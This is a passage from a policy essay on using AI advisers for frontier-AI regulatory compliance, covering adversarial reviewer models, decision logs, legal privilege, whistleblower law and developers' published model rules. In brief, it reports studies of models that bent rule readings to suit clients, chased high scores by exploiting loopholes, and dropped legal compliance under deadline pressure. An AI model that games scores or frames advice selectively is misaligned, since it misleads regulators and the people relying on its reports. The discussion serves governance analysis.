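If the employee had instead asked for the lightest defensible route to a Tuesday release, the model could have written a confident memo stating that the score had risen eight points since March and that the threshold was ten. Every sentence would have been true, but the memo would have left out the margin of error and the 30-minute limit because neither helps the argument. The company would then have released 4.3 without a report.

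A position is "defensible" if somebody could argue for it. That standard is much like "viable" in the tax experiments, where models accepted many strategies that could not work. The company also can't count on the model to object, since the SocioHack model rarely refused to pursue a high score and missed most of its own loopholes on review.

### Separating research from drafting

In the worked filing, the model that researched the law had no information about which answer the company wanted. A drafting model would write the final memo only after the officer had decided. This separation addresses motivated reading, in which an adviser picks the interpretation that benefits the client. The main evidence for it is indirect. Choi and colleagues found that some models changed their reading of an ambiguous tax rule to suit the client, which required being able to identify the cheaper reading.

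Nobody appears to have tested the separation on real filings, and it will be imperfect, because a model that reads a list of changes to a commercial product can guess that the company wants to release it. The company can easily test whether its preference affects the conclusion by running the research step twice, once with a note that it hopes to avoid a report and once with a note that it hopes to publish one. If the conclusion changes, the officer knows not to rely on it.

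### A reviewer with the opposite job

The second model addresses one-sided argument. Some evidence for this comes from experiments on AI debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read. When two models argued for opposite answers and quoted the text, people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Debate also worked better than a single adviser arguing for one answer. The questions had known answers, though, and the judges had nothing to gain from a wrong one, unlike a compliance officer with a product launch approaching.

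The company should be cautious about telling a reviewer to object. In a 2001 study of people, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought less creatively when someone played devil's advocate than when a member really disagreed. A reviewer told to object will also object to every trivial update, and officers will learn to skip its section. The company should therefore require each objection to include a fact that someone can check or a test that someone can run. In the example, the 30-minute limit changed the decision because the team could repeat the test.

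The reviewer must also make different mistakes from the first model. Suppose the first model wrongly clears 10% of the updates that need a report. If the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 2% of those updates go unreported. If the reviewer comes from the same model family and repeats 80% of the errors, 8% go unreported. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, mixing model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

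If the reviewer is an outside model, the developer must show unreleased test results to a competitor's system. The developer can avoid that by running another company's open-weight model on its own computers. The open model will probably be weaker than the developer's own, but it doesn't need to be better at legal reasoning to check for missing facts.

### Keeping the log

The log should record the facts supplied, the exact instructions, every answer, how many times anyone asked the question, and the version of each model. Without it, a company could ask seven times, keep the one convenient memo, and leave no trace of the other answers. Logs can also reveal plain conflicts with a rule, as the answers usually did in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. Logs can't show considerations that the model never wrote down.

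California law requires little of this. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute has no similar rule for records explaining a decision not to publish. Five years would be a sensible period for keeping those records too.

### Legal privilege

Lawyers will often advise a company against showing such a log to anyone. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to information that employees give their company's lawyers. A log that a legal department creates while advising on SB 53 may therefore be privileged. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company couldn't hide the 45% score by putting it in a letter to a lawyer.

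Privilege is less certain when no lawyer is involved. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that exchanges a criminal defendant had with Claude without a lawyer's direction were not privileged. Companies can respond by routing all regulatory questions for an AI system through the legal department, which may improve the advice but will also make the records harder to obtain.

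Sharing the log voluntarily can also expose it to others, because most American appeals courts hold that a company that gives privileged material to the government loses the protection against everyone else, including people who sue it. The EU's highest court, by contrast, held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers were not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. If the same approach applied to the AI Act, the Commission could read a log that privilege would keep from California's attorney general.

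A company can reduce the problem by keeping two records. The first would be an ordinary business record that a regulator could demand, containing the test results, the routes considered and the number of times anyone asked. The second would contain the legal advice. The separation won't be perfect, because the reason for rejecting a route is often legal. Lawmakers could do better by copying a banking rule. Under a 2006 federal law, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor doesn't waive the privilege against others. A similar clause for frontier AI would remove a good reason for companies to refuse to share logs.

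### Telling the regulator about the AI

Neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice plainly requires a developer to tell the regulator that an AI system helped decide whether to file. Some courts have tried disclosure rules for legal documents. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Some judges then began to require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they had checked its output. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed such a rule for all its cases but dropped it in 2024. Critics argued that lawyers already had to check what they filed.

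The same criticism applies to a general label. If every developer uses AI for every submission, an official learns nothing from the words "prepared with AI assistance". A useful disclosure would state whether the adviser was the product under review or a related system, which parts of the work it did, which model reviewed that work, and how many routes the company considered. The regulator could then direct its limited checks to the cases with the greatest conflict of interest. There is no direct evidence that such disclosures improve filings, but they would take very little extra work if the company already kept a log.

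### Liability and the named officer

Requiring a signature addresses diffuse responsibility, where the employee trusts the model, the manager trusts the employee, and nobody examines the reasons for the choice. The signature matters most when a wrong answer has consequences.

A large developer that wrongly skips a report can violate SB 53 in up to three ways. It has failed to publish a required document and may have failed to follow its own framework. If it then tells a journalist that it complied, it may also have made a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The penalty applies to each violation, so a court would have to decide whether one decision can count as more than one violation.

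The ban on false statements does little on its own against a decision not to file, because a memo kept inside the company is hard to describe as a misleading statement to anyone. Once the company makes a statement, the statute's good-faith exception becomes important. An officer who read the opposing case and explained why it failed has a much better claim to that exception than one who approved the memo's seventh draft.

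European law puts more money at stake. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, and the maximum fine is the same as for other breaches. Because negligence is enough, a company can't avoid a fine just by showing that it believed its AI adviser. The AI Act already treats human advisers this way, since a company whose lawyers reply for it remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong.

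Neither law fines the officer. American securities law, by contrast, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Nothing comparable applies to a frontier developer's decision that an update needs no report, so the officer mainly risks their job and reputation.

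A developer can still make sign-off binding by writing it into the framework that SB 53 requires. The law requires the framework to describe internal governance practices and requires the developer to follow it. If the framework says that a named officer must read an opposing review before any decision not to report, skipping that step violates the law. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

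### Employees who disagree

An officer can sign a bad decision, so the company has more reason to decide well if the others who worked on the decision can safely report problems with it.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's frontier AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

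The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the attack test for version 4.3 probably qualifies, but a product manager who saw the seven drafts probably doesn't. Contractors are excluded because they aren't employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

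"Illusion" is a slight overstatement, because the statute leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute. The larger gap is in the coverage of lawful conduct. An employee who thinks the company chose a misleading comparison but broke no rule is protected only if the choice creates a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Much regulatory arbitrage will not reach that threshold. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and suppliers' staff.

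Employees can report only what they know. If an AI system does the research, the drafting and the review, the log may be the only record of what happened, so someone outside the small group that controls it needs to be allowed to read it.

### Duties borrowed from tax advisers

Professions that advise people on how to satisfy a regulator already have written rules. The closest model is Circular 230, the US Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the tax authority. Several of its duties would work as instructions for a compliance tool.

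- Written advice must rest on reasonable assumptions and consider all relevant facts that the adviser knows or should know.
- The adviser may not take into account the chance that the authority will never audit the return.
- An adviser who discovers an error or omission in an earlier return must promptly tell the client and explain the consequences.
- The adviser must tell the client about likely penalties and about any chance to avoid them through disclosure.

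The rule on audits removes the chance of escaping detection from the cost formula, so an adviser would judge a memo as if an official would read it. The experiment by Okamoto and colleagues offers only limited support for this rule, because the instructions that restored one model's full compliance described both a large fine and a likely audit.

Tax practice also shows how badly professional duties can fail. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG, whose staff were subject to Circular 230, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters it had sold to wealthy clients and agreed to pay $456 million. The shelters earned high fees, and a favourable opinion was part of what clients bought. An AI vendor that advertises faster approvals has a similar incentive to give favourable advice.

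The people who build the tool also have a code, though a weaker one. AAAI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct*, from a leading association of AI researchers, says AI professionals should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. It treats deliberately misleading claims as violations. It also says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act on a risk, but that careless reports can do harm. The code is weaker because AI engineers don't need a licence, whereas tax advisers who break their rules can lose the right to practise before the tax authority.

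### Published rules for models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules matter here because, at least in theory, they apply no matter what a compliance employee types.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to act as a highly ethical and competent professional would, which includes following relevant laws and standards. It counts technically true statements and selective framing as deception if they are meant to mislead. That would cover the one-page memo about the eight-point rise if the company sent it to a regulator. The constitution also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people, which bears directly on the conflict of interest in a model advising its own developer. However, when Anthropic's compliance team asks for help, Anthropic is also the client, and any adviser gives weight to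 a client's goals.

OpenAI's Model Spec states that its models must not engage in illegal activity. By default, they should not mislead the user by making false statements or withholding information that would change the user's understanding. In a compliance department, the user acts for the company, so a model could tell the employee everything about the 30-minute limit and then, on request, help write a document that omits it.

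Both documents say the model should not report to the authorities on its own. Anthropic's says Claude should rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. OpenAI's says a model should not act as an enforcer of law or morality. This is sensible because a model that misread "substantially modified" could repeatedly send false accusations to a state office. But it also means the model's objections reach only the people who asked the question, unless the company sends its logs to someone else.

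Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September. A Microsoft model must fail its task if success would "meaningfully violate the code" (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). It also may not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. The first rule addresses deadline pressure, and the second would help keep a decision log complete. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that any AI system to which the model delegates work must operate under at least the same safety limits. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent ask another to find a loophole.

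Microsoft's draft code has a narrower reach than headlines suggested. Its rule about failing a task concerns violations of the code, which is separate from the law. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others it hosts, as Hennis points out, and it doesn't change legal obligations. Microsoft isn't yet using it in training. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use that version to guide development from 2027, and that it describes the code as no substitute for legal or governance processes.

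Written rules describe how a developer intends its AI to behave, but training may not produce that behavior. In the purchasing experiment, an instruction to obey the law rarely restored full compliance under deadline pressure. A company should therefore test its compliance tool on cases like version 4.3, with and without the deadline, before trusting the published rules.

### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the proposal for automatability triggers, and several colleagues suggested a more general rule in 2025. Under it, developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. A principal therefore can't profit by handing an illegal task to someone else.

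For a compliance tool, this would forbid the clearest abuses. A law-following model would refuse to report a six-point rise when the tests showed twelve, or to call an update minor when it was confident the law required a report.

The main objection is that arbitrage is usually legal. The developer in the worked filing could have argued that its first memo followed the framework exactly, because the framework set no time limit for the attack test. A model that obeyed only the letter of the law would have approved that memo, and it could have kept searching for similar gaps without breaking a rule. Such a model might even make arbitrage safer for the company by removing the illegal options.

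*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which O'Keefe contributed, allows for a stricter version. It lets the designer choose whether the model interprets rules by their text or by their purpose. A model that reads by text would pass monthly four-point updates, while one that reads by purpose would check why the company had split them. Since California's legislature asked for a liberal construction of SB 53, reading by purpose is closer to how a court might read the statute.

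Purposive reading is harder to build. Kolt and colleagues thought AI systems could not yet do the moral and legal reasoning that some versions require, but expected this to improve. A model might also interpret a law's purpose too broadly and refuse to help a small firm use an exemption that lawmakers wrote for small firms. A developer that trains the model also influences how the model interprets that purpose.

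Deciding which country's law an AI system should follow is also a problem. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is. A company that can influence this choice can again make the first of its four decisions, this time within the AI tool.

They describe obedience to law as a "lower bound" for AI conduct and say it can't replace regulation of the companies themselves. A practical compromise would be for a filing tool to refuse illegal routes, and to allow lawful ones that seem to defeat a rule's purpose only if it flags them to the officer who signs. With version 4.3, the company could still have chosen the comparison that needed no report, but the officer would have had to sign beneath a sentence explaining that the product kept running beyond the 30 minutes the test covered.
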